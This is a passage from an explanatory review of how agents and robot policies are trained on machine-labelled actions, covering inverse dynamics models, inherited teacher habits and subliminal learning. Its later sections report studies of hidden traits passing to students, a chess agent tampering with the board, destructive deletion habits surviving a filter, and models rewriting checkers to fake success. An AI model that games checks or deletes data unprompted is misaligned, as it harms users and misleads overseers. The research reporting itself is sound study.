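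The experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of self-training, because the less accurate labels were also the student's own. Song and colleagues didn't train a student on labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 70.5% on the accuracy test, close to TongUI. If those labels had harmed UI-TARS just as much, low accuracy would be the likely cause. Adding random errors to the IDM's labels until their accuracy fell to 72.3% would also be a useful test. With only two labellers, the results show that better labels can turn a loss into a gain, but not at what accuracy this happens.

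### Accuracy on real videos

Song and colleagues drew the test examples from the same automated browsing that produced the IDM's training data, so the examples resembled what the IDM was trained on but not what TongUI was trained on. Neither model's figure measures accuracy on the YouTube tutorials, where people work purposefully in Photoshop or a spreadsheet.

On tutorials, the IDM will also make some errors that the test could not reveal. It has no label for keyboard shortcuts, because they are rare in the browsing data. Song and colleagues note that most shortcuts have an equivalent in a menu or toolbar, so an agent can usually do without them. But when a presenter presses Ctrl+Z, the IDM must still assign one of its six actions, all of which are wrong. The IDM also records that a scroll took place but does not predict its distance. These errors are systematic. The agents' gains were smaller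 in the code editor VS Code and in operating-system tasks, which Song and colleagues attribute to the amount of typing and code editing these tasks require.

In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) labelled videos with two models, one to find when each action occurs and the other to supply its details. Both were trained on desktop recordings with exact logs. On 23 hours of held-out recordings, the first model found 70% of the actions, and 88% of the actions it reported were real. It found 76% of clicks but only 8% of key presses, which often leave little trace on the screen. Human reviewers checked ten unseen YouTube tutorials and estimated that the model found about 70% of the actions there too.

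Reviewers then judged whether 500 actions that the second model inferred from unseen tutorials would plausibly have produced the changes on the screen. They accepted 65.8% of them, including 71.3% of clicks, 67.1% of typing actions and 36.2% of key presses. If the two rates are independent, fewer than half of the presenters' actions entered the dataset with usable details. This suggests how far accuracy on real tutorials may fall below the 90% that labellers reach on recordings like their training data. The tests were too different to show whether this labeller was worse than the one in *Watch and Learn*.

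### Noisy labels first, clean labels second

Labels of this quality still proved useful in *VideoAgentTrek*. Lu and colleagues converted 39,000 videos into 1.52 million steps, about 26 billion tokens of training data. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these steps, then on 8 billion tokens of human-recorded trajectories with clean labels. They intended the videos to teach the model what many programs look like and where things are on the screen, and the clean data to then settle how it acts.

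With the clean stage alone, the model completed 9.3% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, with either 20 or 50 steps per task. With the noisy stage first, it completed 14.1% in 20 steps and 15.8% in 50. Adding the noisy stage also raised accuracy from 64.1% to 69.3% on AgentNetBench, which compares single actions with those of human demonstrators. Half of the video data was enough for most of the improvement, with scores of 13.3% on OSWorld-Verified and 68.1% on AgentNetBench.

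These results show that a large set of noisy labels can be useful when training on clean data follows. They are weaker evidence on whether label accuracy matters, because the experiments varied the amount of video data but not the accuracy of its labels. The model with both stages also trained on more than four times as many tokens. Some of its gain may have come from training on so many screenshots, from the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote for each step using the narrator's words, or from a small set of examples that match descriptions to positions on the screen. A fairer test of label quality would keep the videos and the second stage fixed and change only the labeller.

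The order of the stages is also untested. No run in the comparison trained the model on the noisy and clean data together, so the benefit of putting the clean data last is a reasonable assumption, not a finding. Comparing the scores with those from *Watch and Learn* doesn't resolve this, because the two papers report different starting scores for Qwen 2.5-VL. Song and colleagues raised it from 1.9% to 13.0% with video labels alone, while Lu and colleagues give its starting score as 4.5%.

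The Minecraft work offers some indirect support for finishing training on accurately labelled data. After the main training, Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on one of two smaller datasets. After fine-tuning on IDM-labelled videos of the early game, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as before but learned nothing new. After fine-tuning on contractor recordings, whose labels were exact, it made 213 times as many and began to craft wooden and stone tools. But the contractors had been told to build a house within ten minutes, so their recordings also contained more of the relevant behaviour. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from the labels.

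### Actions for generated robot video

Most videos of manipulation show human hands, and a robot's joints differ from a person's. One solution is to generate video of the robot doing the task and infer actions from that, as DreamGen, a system from 2025, does. According to *VeriTouch* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), DreamGen adapts a video-generating model to a particular robot, generates clips of the robot following an instruction, and labels them with an IDM or with a model of abstract, learned actions. A developer can also use an IDM while the robot is working. A video model predicts the next frame, and the IDM infers the action that leads to it. Morin and colleagues prove that with unlimited unlabelled video and large enough models, this produces the same policy as labelling the videos with the IDM and training a policy to imitate the labelled actions. A poor IDM therefore limits both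 methods.

Actions inferred from generated video cannot be checked against true actions, because no robot made the movement. The video may also be wrong. For example, if an object moves before the gripper touches it, an action that accurately matches the video will fail. Researchers therefore often replay the inferred actions to see whether they accomplish the task.

*VeriTouch* tested four IDMs by replaying their labels on a real robot arm. The IDMs labelled 50 held-out recordings of real demonstrations, so errors from the video generator could not affect the results. There were ten recordings for each of five tasks, such as picking up an egg and pressing a charger into its socket. The paper's own IDM succeeded in 94% of replays, a rival called EVA in 84%, DreamGen's in 74%, and the paper's reconstruction of a fourth in 70%. DreamGen's IDM receives only the first and last frames of a short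 interval. *VeriTouch* points out that these frames can look similar even if the gripper closes at different times, and that the frames in between show when it closed.

Average accuracy was a poor guide to whether a replay would succeed. When the team removed the part of their IDM that corrects the gripper, the average error over all parts of the action rose by only 2%, but replay success fell from 94% to 74%. Removing a set of simple colour and shape measurements instead reduced the average error by 11%, yet success still fell from 94% to 88%, though that is a drop of only three replays out of 50. The gripper's error rose in both cases, by 49% and 39% respectively. An arm that is a few millimetres off may still reach the egg, but a gripper that closes at the wrong moment will probably drop it.

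These replays don't measure the effect on a policy, because the team did not train policies on the rival IDMs' labels. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of that effect for one error. Its system, RoboTryOn, uses ideas from software that shows shoppers in different clothes. It replaces the arms and hands in a video of a person doing a task with the robot's, while keeping the motion and the scene. An IDM then infers the robot's joint positions from frames one second apart.

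The IDM estimated the wrist's position less accurately than a separate program that reconstructs the human hand in 3D from the original video. Lee and colleagues therefore take the wrist position from that reconstruction and correct the arm using inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put the hand in a given place. They keep the IDM's predictions for the fingers.

They tested the correction on a two-armed robot. On four pick-and-place tasks for which they also had real robot demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 75.9% of trials with corrected labels and 65.2% without the correction. On seven tasks with only human video, the figures were 73.0% and 48.0%. Correcting the wrist errors therefore raised success by 25 points on the tasks without real demonstrations, compared with 10.7 points on the tasks with them. Lee and colleagues add that many of the movements in the seven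 tasks were outside the IDM's own training data, so its labels were probably worse there as well. Even the uncorrected labels were far better than none, since a policy trained only on the real demonstrations scored 47.3% on the first group of tasks and 3.1% on the second.

Another option is to map the reconstructed human hand directly onto the robot's instead of using the IDM. In a simulated copy of the scenes, replaying these labels succeeded in 34.8% of 66 episodes, compared with 69.7% for RoboTryOn's labels. The robot's hand usually reached the object but failed to grip it securely, because the reconstruction had small errors and the robot's hand is shaped differently from a human's. The reconstruction therefore gave worse finger labels than the IDM, though its wrist labels were better.

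Video doesn't show how strong a grip is, so neither source can supply grip force, and Lee and colleagues consider the labels too imprecise for tasks such as tight insertion. The IDM always labels the robot's neck and base as still, because neither moved in its training recordings. Those labels are correct for video shot from a fixed position, but if the camera were worn by someone walking around a kitchen, they would be wrong whenever the robot needed to turn its head or move. Labelling more video with the same IDM would repeat the error.

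## What does a new policy inherit from the older policy that supplied its actions?

An older policy can label a recording with the actions it would take in the same place, regardless of what happened there. Those actions may not suit the new task. In robot navigation, for example, researchers noticed one of the older policy's unwanted tendencies and changed the training objective to limit it.

### Labels for paths that no robot took

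In *LeLaN*, Hirose, Glossop and colleagues (2024) set out to train a robot to follow instructions such as "go to the office chair". They had about 130 hours of video: 31 hours from robots in office buildings, 82.5 hours of YouTube tours of homes, streets and shopping malls, and 15.7 hours they filmed while walking. The robots had mostly kept to the middle of corridors and rarely headed for an object, so a policy trained to copy even a perfect log of their movements would have learned the wrong task.

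For each frame, the labelling pipeline uses Segment Anything, an image-segmentation model, to outline the objects, then crops the image around each one. The VLM CogVLM describes the crop. GPT-3.5 rejects descriptions that express uncertainty about the object and turns the rest into several instructions of the form "Go to X". A depth-estimation model converts the frame into a cloud of 3D points, and the median of the points inside the outline becomes the object's position. NoMaD, an existing navigation policy, then takes the crop as its goal image and plans a path that avoids collisions. NoMaD was built for photographs taken at the goal, so Hirose and colleagues first fine-tuned it with crops in half of the training examples.

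Hirose and colleagues' multi-stage labelling process produced about 20 million instructions for 4.5 million objects outlined in 819,000 images. The person filming had usually walked past the object, such as a chair, and the label describes how a robot could have gone to it. There is therefore no recorded action to check the label against, and the same problem affects actions inferred from generated video. They judged the labels by how well the trained robot performed, so their results don't show which stage introduced an error.

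### A teacher that avoids the target

The student outputs 24 pairs of forward and turning speeds, v and ω, and a model of the robot's motion converts them into positions p̂. Training minimises

J = (p\* − p̂_last)² + ε · Σ (p̄ₖ − p̂ₖ)² + Σ [(vₖ₊₁ − vₖ)² + (ωₖ₊₁ − ωₖ)²]

The first term is the squared distance between the object, at p\*, and the student's final position, so it rewards reaching the target. The second rewards staying close to NoMaD's path p̄, and the third discourages jerky movement. Without the second term, the student learns to drive straight at the target even when there are obstacles in the way.

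NoMaD avoids obstacles well, but it also avoids the object the robot is supposed to reach. It steers away more strongly as the robot gets closer, and sometimes prevents the robot from arriving. Hirose and colleagues therefore set ε to zero when the target is less than a metre away. They also trained the student to reach objects first, then added NoMaD's term. Giving that term much more weight made the student worse at reaching its target.

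In the main evaluation of 150 trials with 28 objects, the robot got within 20 centimetres of the right object 89% of the time. The best baseline, which combined an object detector, a depth estimator and a conventional motion planner, did so 67% of the time. This evaluation left out NoMaD's term, so the 89% is evidence only for the machine-written instructions and estimated positions. Evidence about the inherited actions comes from a separate test with obstacles.

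| Policy | Obstacle in the way | No obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 40% | 67% |
| LeLaN without NoMaD's term | 13% | 89% |
| LeLaN with NoMaD's term | 60% | 77% |

Successes in the obstacle test rose from two to nine out of 15, a large gain despite the small number of trials. The 12-point drop without obstacles would be expected if the new policy kept some of NoMaD's avoidance, but the version with NoMaD's term also received earlier camera images and used a modified network, either of which could have contributed. At these success rates, learning from NoMaD raises the overall success rate if an obstacle blocks more than about a fifth of trips.

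The correction was possible because this habit depends on the distance to the target, which the pipeline had already estimated. A habit of always passing obstacles on the right could not be switched off this way. The correction can also fail when the distance estimate is wrong. If the depth model places a target chair at 1.5 metres when it is really 0.8 metres away, NoMaD's term stays on and trains the student to avoid the chair.

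The policy also had trouble telling identical objects apart by position, for example when asked to go to the leftmost of two doors. The labelling chain may be partly responsible, because the VLM described each object from a cropped image, which often leaves out the other door. Few instructions could therefore have depended on which door was further left.

### Where LeLaN's labels went next

When other researchers reuse a labelled dataset, its errors spread to policies whose developers never ran the models that labelled it. *OmniVLA* (Hirose, Glossop and colleagues, 2025) trains a navigation VLA that accepts a goal as words, an image or a position. According to its project page, the 9,500 hours of training data include LeLaN's released instructions and synthetic actions.

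LeLaN makes up little more than 1% of those hours, but it supplies four of every seven training examples in the configuration that Hirose and colleagues published with the code. Developers often give a small dataset more weight when it is the main source of an ability, in this case following language, but this also gives more weight to any errors in it.

According to the project page, large-scale data collection often introduces noise that can reduce accuracy. The team addressed this with more machine labelling. For FrodoBots-2K, a collection of sidewalk drives by small robots, they used synthetic actions from the relabelling model MBRA. For video from cars, they trained a new relabelling model, because a car's movements are a poor guide to how a small robot should move. The page gives no error rate for the old or new labels.

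*AsyncVLA* (Hirose, Glossop and colleagues, 2026) started from OmniVLA's weights and added a small policy that runs on the robot and reacts to people while the large model is still computing. LeLaN supplied a third of the training examples. Because LeLaN has no original actions, the loss on its examples this time used only the final position, which should be near the target. NoMaD's paths were therefore not used directly in the new training, but they may still influence AsyncVLA through the weights it started from.

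The AsyncVLA experiments don't show whether the new policy inherits errors from the policy that supplied its actions. With AsyncVLA, the robot reached goal positions without a collision in 85% of trials, compared with 45% for OmniVLA, but the comparison was designed to test the effect of WiFi delays. A trial also counted as a success if the robot came within a metre of the goal, so a tendency to stop short would often go unnoticed. The paper reports no error rate for the LeLaN labels.

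### Keeping the recorded path

A developer can avoid inheriting an older policy's actions by keeping the recorded actions and using a model only for the language instructions. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation*, did this with about 100 hours of robot drives from FrodoBots-2K and another outdoor dataset, RECON. The recordings contain camera images and paths but no instructions.

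A single small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a camera image with the robot's actual path over the next 6.4 seconds drawn on it. It writes a goal that fits the path, such as "navigate past the parked car", and a short account of the scene and the reason for the movement. The student receives the same image without the drawn path, together with the goal, and has to produce both the reasoning and the path. Its loss has two parts:

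L = D(teacher's reasoning ‖ student's reasoning) + cross-entropy(student's path, recorded path)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two copies' probabilities for each successive word fragment. During training, the teacher's weights slowly follow a moving average of the student's. The method needs no human-written instructions or chain of other models, but the goals are still hindsight labels written by a machine. The policy can also inherit habits from the recorded drives, many of which came from people steering the robots remotely.

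On nine indoor tasks, such as driving to the rightmost of three chairs, this policy succeeded in 84% of trials and OmniVLA in 54%. On four outdoor tasks, they succeeded in 95% and 90%. Each task had ten trials, so the indoor gap is 27 trials out of 90, which is much harder to attribute to chance than the outdoor gap of two trials out of 40.

Better labels can't be credited with the whole indoor gap, because Feng and colleagues tested the released OmniVLA model, which has a different base model and different training data and writes no reasoning before it acts. For every policy, a person checked whether each planned path was safe and sensible, and could make the policy plan again up to three times in a run. The results are therefore for robots under close supervision.

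One comparison in the paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the labelling method. On five of the tasks, the policy trained by self-distillation succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 36% for training on labels written in advance by Claude Opus 5 and 22% for training on labels from a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-VL. NaVILA, another navigation VLA, reached 16% after fine-tuning on the same two datasets.

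Feng and colleagues cite earlier findings that students learn poorly from teachers much more capable than themselves. This might explain the result with Claude's labels, but the frozen Qwen teacher did even worse, though it was the same model as its student. They also point out that a scene has many correct descriptions. A label written in advance gives the student one of them, while self-distillation gives it the teacher's probabilities for each word. That should help when data is scarce, but with enough data, single descriptions drawn from the same teacher would average out to the same probabilities. In self-distillation, the teacher also changes during training. No experiment in the paper tests these two differences separately, so the cause of the very large gap remains unclear.

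### Data that shows only one way to do a task

A new policy can also inherit gaps in the older one's behavior. This is a particular risk when the older policy comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Once the agent finds a method that works, further training makes it try alternatives less and less often.

In *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) train small policies with reinforcement learning and use their successful attempts as training data for large VLAs. A success after T steps earns a reward of γᵀ⁻¹, where γ is slightly below one. With γ at 0.99, a 50-step success is worth 0.61 and a 60-step success 0.55, so training favours the faster method even when both always succeed. A developer could record thousands of successes from such a policy and get nearly the same trajectory each time.

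Yang and colleagues explain why the obvious remedy, an extra reward for variety, can backfire. The usual bonus rewards a policy for visiting states from which another model can identify the policy's strategy. That model has not been trained on new states, so the bonus falls whenever the robot explores. The robot may also receive the bonus for failing in several distinct ways, such as reaching for different wrong objects.

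Their own method looks for variety only among successful attempts. A model first sorts human demonstrations of each task into three patterns, and a policy learns by behaviour cloning to perform whichever pattern it is given. Finally, reinforcement learning improves each pattern separately, with a reward only for success. In a task where the robot had to fit a book into a caddy, the policy learned to turn the book clockwise under one pattern and anticlockwise under another. In a task where a cup blocked an open stove door, it learned both to lift the cup out of the way and to push it aside.

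Reinforcement learning could still merge the patterns again. Yang and colleagues prove that while one pattern is being improved, the pull from successes that belong to the others is at most

√B · √(δ₀ + √(E/2))

Here δ₀ is the chance, before reinforcement learning begins, that the policy performs a different pattern from the one requested. E limits how far training can move the policy from its starting point, and B limits the average squared size of the gradients. The proof also assumes that any gradual change from one pattern to another passes through failed attempts. The bound is quite loose. With δ₀ at 1% and E at 0.02, it is still a third of √B, the most the pull could be without these conditions. The evidence that the patterns stay separate comes mainly from the recorded trajectories. The average distance between them was 26.4, compared with 10.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning,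 and their endpoints varied almost 13 times as much, but their directions of movement were hardly more varied.

To see whether the variety helps a student, Yang and colleagues generated data for LIBERO-90, a benchmark set of 90 simulated robot manipulation tasks. They trained two VLAs, π₀ and OpenVLA, on either the varied data or a similar-sized dataset from ordinary reinforcement learning. They then briefly fine-tuned each model on human demonstrations of 40 other tasks.

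| Earlier training data | π₀ | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None from LIBERO-90 | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Several strategies per task | 16.5% | 16.7% |

The varied data gave better results for both models and in all four task groups. But π₀ gained only three points, and half of OpenVLA's gain came from one group, where success rose from 19.1% to 34.2%. All the scores are low because the models had fewer than three passes through the new demonstrations. Kadam and Parsa give OpenVLA's usual average on LIBERO as 76.5%, and 97.1% with an improved fine-tuning recipe. The experiment shows that variety helps a model adapt quickly to new tasks, but the advantage might shrink with longer fine-tuning.

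The method's patterns come from human demonstrations, so it can't add much variety beyond what the demonstrators provided. Yang and colleagues themselves argue that human demonstrators tend to use only a few efficient strategies.

Variety can also make data harder to learn from. LeLaN's objective uses squared distances from NoMaD's path. If NoMaD passed a box on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, the path with the lowest average squared distance would go straight into the box. Kadam and Parsa note that policies that generate actions by diffusion can represent both routes. For a student that averages, a teacher that always responds to a situation in the same way is easier to copy, and may be all a developer needs for a single narrow task.

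### Can a student surpass its teacher?

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would succeed as often as the teacher. Students usually fall somewhat short, as the Fara-1.5 web agents did. In chess, Zhang and colleagues showed that a student can outperform the players it learns from by averaging out their scattered mistakes. A developer with only one teacher needs some other way to surpass it.

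Selecting trajectories by outcome can help a new policy outperform the older one that produced them. Suppose an older agent completes a task in 30% of its attempts. Five independent attempts will include at least one success 83% of the time. A student trained only on the successes may well exceed 30% if those attempts involved better decisions. If they succeeded only because a web page happened to load quickly, copying them gains nothing. Selection also cannot remove a habit that is equally common in successes and failures.

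Discarding failures also wastes information. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a training method that keeps them. A learned value function estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and the policy takes this estimate as an input, so it can learn from bad actions without treating them as examples to follow. Researchers applied RECAP to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest tasks, it more than doubled the number completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. This is good evidence that a policy can improve on the one that produced its data. But the data also included human demonstrations and expert corrections, so the improvement can't be attributed solely to the robot's own attempts.

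A policy can also learn from several specialists, as *MM-Nav* does. This navigation VLA with a 360-degree view learns different navigation skills from synthetic data produced by several expert policies. Whether such a student surpasses its teachers depends on the measure. For example, three specialists might each succeed 90% of the time on their own task and 10% on the other two, for an average of 37%. A student that succeeds 80% of the time on all three tasks has more than twice any teacher's average, but is worse than the relevant specialist on every task. That may be a good trade for a generalist policy, but it doesn't mean the student has found a better way to do any of the tasks.

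A student can also learn from a teacher that had more information. In Feng and colleagues' work, Qwen2.5-VL without further training failed every trial when asked to drive to the left-hand chair. But it could write useful goals and reasoning when shown the path a robot had taken. After self-distillation, it succeeded in all ten trials of the same task without seeing the path. The improvement came from the recorded drives, which contained good movements that the teacher could explain but not produce.

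Speed can matter as much as better decisions. LeLaN's student takes 0.054 seconds to choose an action on the robot's own computer, while the best baseline, which runs an object detector and a depth estimator during the drive, takes 2.8 seconds. When Hirose and colleagues moved the target after the robot had set off, the student reached it in 83% of trials and the baseline in none, though this test used only six objects. The slow computation by NoMaD and the models that labelled LeLaN's video happened before training, so the student could learn from them all without running them.

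## Can an unwanted habit pass through data that has been cleaned of it?

NoMaD's habit of steering away from its target was visible in the paths it produced, so Hirose and colleagues could notice and correct for it. A developer who finds such a habit can also remove the trajectories that contain it. Experiments with language models show that removing them may not be enough. A student model can acquire a habit from data with no visible trace of it, and some habits stay in the data because they help a trajectory pass the filter.

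### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, which they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats it. The teacher model is given an instruction saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. It then continues sequences of random numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction and trains on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, it names the owl more often than a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

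Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the data was computer code or written-out reasoning, and when the trait was a general tendency towards harmful behaviour. But a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found the same limit for a skill. They trained a teacher to count letters and gave students its answers to unrelated questions. Students with the same base model as the teacher improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% on letter counting. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, which was trained on an ordinary teacher's answers.

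Some algebra shows why a shared starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and θ₀ + d the teacher's weights after a small change d gave it the trait. For any input x, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, and the overlap of this step with d is

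dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

So whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher never moves the student against the change that gave the teacher the trait, and usually moves it slightly in the same direction. If the student starts from other weights, the difference between the two models no longer equals that change, and the argument fails. The argument also holds only for small changes, and it doesn't establish that the student will move far enough to show the trait.

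*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses the simplest example, also from Cloud and colleagues. A small network learns to recognise handwritten digits, but some extra outputs receive no training. A student with the same starting weights then learns to reproduce only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student learns something about digits even though its training data contains no images of them.

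In language models, the change seems to be mostly a shift in one direction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how the instruction to love an animal changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. On average, the instruction adds a particular vector to the teacher's activations, and training on the numbers the teacher generated adds a similar vector to the student's. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the data, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. The vector also helps predict which traits will transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector directly to the original model did not make the model name the animal, and the students of those teachers did not acquire the preference either.

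### How reliable is the effect?

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the original result, but the effect varied widely in size. After training on numbers from a teacher prompted to prefer Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. When the teacher favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen student named that animal less often than the control did. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

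The main criticism comes from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a compact correction to them. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest when the correction was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standard instruction as its training, but in 12.9% when they left the instruction out. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training. These findings narrow the risk but don't remove it, because LoRA is widely used.

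Dubiński and colleagues report the most relevant result for agents. They altered a teacher's activations so that it cheated in a chess environment where the only way to win was to tamper with the game, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on 100,000 of its number sequences then tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers. However, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely outputs at each step, which hold much more information than the numbers it wrote. A trajectory dataset normally contains only the chosen actions.

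A labeller may pass on an unwanted habit without writing any of the training data. In experiments by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, students wrote their own answers to harmless prompts, and a misaligned teacher only supplied the probability it would have given to each word fragment. The students became misaligned, more so than when they imitated answers that the teacher had written. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the teacher's contribution to one score for each whole answer. Their students wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a teacher that had been prompted or trained to prefer one animal scored how likely each list was. Kim and Choi established a shift towards the teacher's animal in 17 of 48 settings. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names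 by only about 7%, which would rarely alter an answer.

### A deletion habit in filtered trajectories

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a harmful habit, rather than a preference for owls, in a setup closer to a real pipeline than training on random numbers. They fine-tuned a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, such as dealing with a file that contained an exploit. They then gave the teacher harmless office tasks, such as recording the results of a load test, and a set of tools that included destructive ones.

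The teacher wrote 400 trajectories, each a plan of a sentence or two. It often deleted things for no reason, for example proposing to delete an incident review file when asked to record the review's outcome. Dang and colleagues discarded every trajectory that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words such as "remove", "wipe" and "clean". They ran the whole procedure three times, each with a different seed for the random choices made in training, and 64, 245 and 127 trajectories survived. The student, another copy of Llama-3.1-8B, trained only on the surviving trajectories, which totalled about 1,600 words per run on average.

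In each of the test's 100 ambiguous tasks, the agent could delete something or take a milder action. For example, it could delete or suspend an account that had broken the terms of service. The student's first real action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the model before training.

Two controls show that the deletion habit explains only part of this increase. In one, the student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. In the other, the teacher was trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one. Dang and colleagues built a second test in which the tools actually ran in a simulated system. The agent had up to eight turns and could look up information without penalty before acting.

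| Model | Single turn: destructive first action | Multiple turns: destructive first action | Multiple turns: something destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the single-turn test, even harmless teachers raised the rate. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the short plans, which taught the students to commit to one action immediately, and some of those actions happened to be destructive. When the agents could investigate first, the controls' first actions were destructive only slightly more often than the original model's. The deletion teacher's student stayed 20 points above the reversible-action control, and this gap is the best estimate of how much of the habit itself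 passed through the filter.

The students' single-turn rates varied widely across the three training seeds, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The lowest barely exceeded the reversible-action control's average, so a developer who ran the pipeline once could easily find a large problem or almost none. When the task forbade destruction, students in nearly every configuration still obeyed in at least 97% of trials.

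The evidence from more realistic software is weak. For TerminalBench, a benchmark of shell tasks, Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to give every user full access to files, then replaced each command that did so with a restrictive one before training the student. The student changed permissions in 26 tasks, and in two of them its first command to do so granted full access. The original model never did this in 85 tasks. Dang and colleagues ran the evaluation only once and say the result can't be distinguished from noise.

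A habit that appears only under certain conditions would be especially hard to find by testing. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete things only when the task contained a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit the habit. But this teacher had seen half as many examples of deletion, so its habit may have been weaker. Dubiński and colleagues did transfer a conditional habit. Their teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, and students trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and none of the others.

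### What carried the deletion habit?

The filter might have missed some destructive plans that used unusual words, so Dang and colleagues had a second language model check the surviving trajectories for any hint of destruction. This model had correctly classified eight test cases, which is a very small test. It found one more trajectory to remove, a plan to purge old records. Transfer did not fall afterwards, averaging 41.8% compared with 35.5% before the audit. In the least affected student, the rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8% after this single removal, which shows how unstable the training is.

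The style of the plans also doesn't explain how the habit passed to the student. The deletion teacher wrote much shorter plans than the original model, but the control teachers used the same short form, and their students did not start deleting things in the multi-turn test. The deletion teacher's visible actions don't explain it either. In the filtered data, they were milder on average than those of the reversible-action control, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious.

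Filtering may pass on the habit through the examples it removes. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion teacher's trajectories but almost none from the control teachers, and it left trajectories for only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 task prompts. If a teacher proposes deletion whenever a task involves old files, for example, the filter removes all of its trajectories about old files. The student has no examples of handling old files safely, while the control students have many. An auditor that reads one trajectory at a time can't detect this, because every remaining trajectory is harmless.

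The most destructive student had the fewest surviving trajectories, and the least destructive had the most. Eight of ten conditions showed this negative relationship, but it was not statistically significant. The relationship is also ambiguous, because a teacher with a stronger habit loses more trajectories to the filter and would probably pass on more of the habit by any route. The habit can also pass to students without heavy filtering. With models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, most of the data survived, yet the students' deletion rates rose from 3.8% to 33.1% and from 6.6% to 22.8%. A direct test would be to train a student on the control teacher's trajectories, using only the prompts that survived the deletion teacher's filter. If that student also began deleting things, the selection of prompts would be the cause.

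Dang and colleagues could not identify which feature of the data carried the habit, and they suggest that there may not be one. Imitation moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, as in the algebra above, and models with similar weights may behave alike in situations that the data never covered.

This explanation requires a shared base model, and some of the results don't fit it easily. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of single-turn trials, up from 16.2% before training. That increase is smaller than the one a random-task teacher produced in Llama, and Dang and colleagues ran no such control for Qwen, so it may have nothing to do with deletion. In another test, they trained a Llama teacher to use chmod, a command that changes file permissions, as its first action. Its Qwen student did the same in 45% of cases, up from 0% before training.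 This test had only 20 tasks and also lacked a control for Qwen. If the result is real, something other than a shared base model must have transmitted the habit.

### Habits that help a trajectory pass the filter

A simpler failure occurs when the filter tests for the wrong thing. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment to measure this. The agent must combine a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the program that checks it. It can pass by solving the puzzle, but it can also pass by changing the target or rewriting the checker to accept anything. Exploiting a flawed test like this is called reward hacking. Because the true answer is easy to verify, Khalifa and colleagues could count exactly how often it happened.

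About 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini were filtered, as is common, to keep only the 15,599 that passed the check. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it occasionally rewrote the checker, and the filter kept these attempts while removing honest failures. About 1.2% of the remaining trajectories, fewer than 200, were cheats.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models on the puzzle with reinforcement learning alone, using the flawed check as the reward, and only two learned to cheat. They then trained the other models on o4-mini's trajectories before reinforcement learning. These models almost never cheated after the supervised stage, but several began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B eventually cheated in more than 96% of attempts and became worse at solving the puzzles without cheating.

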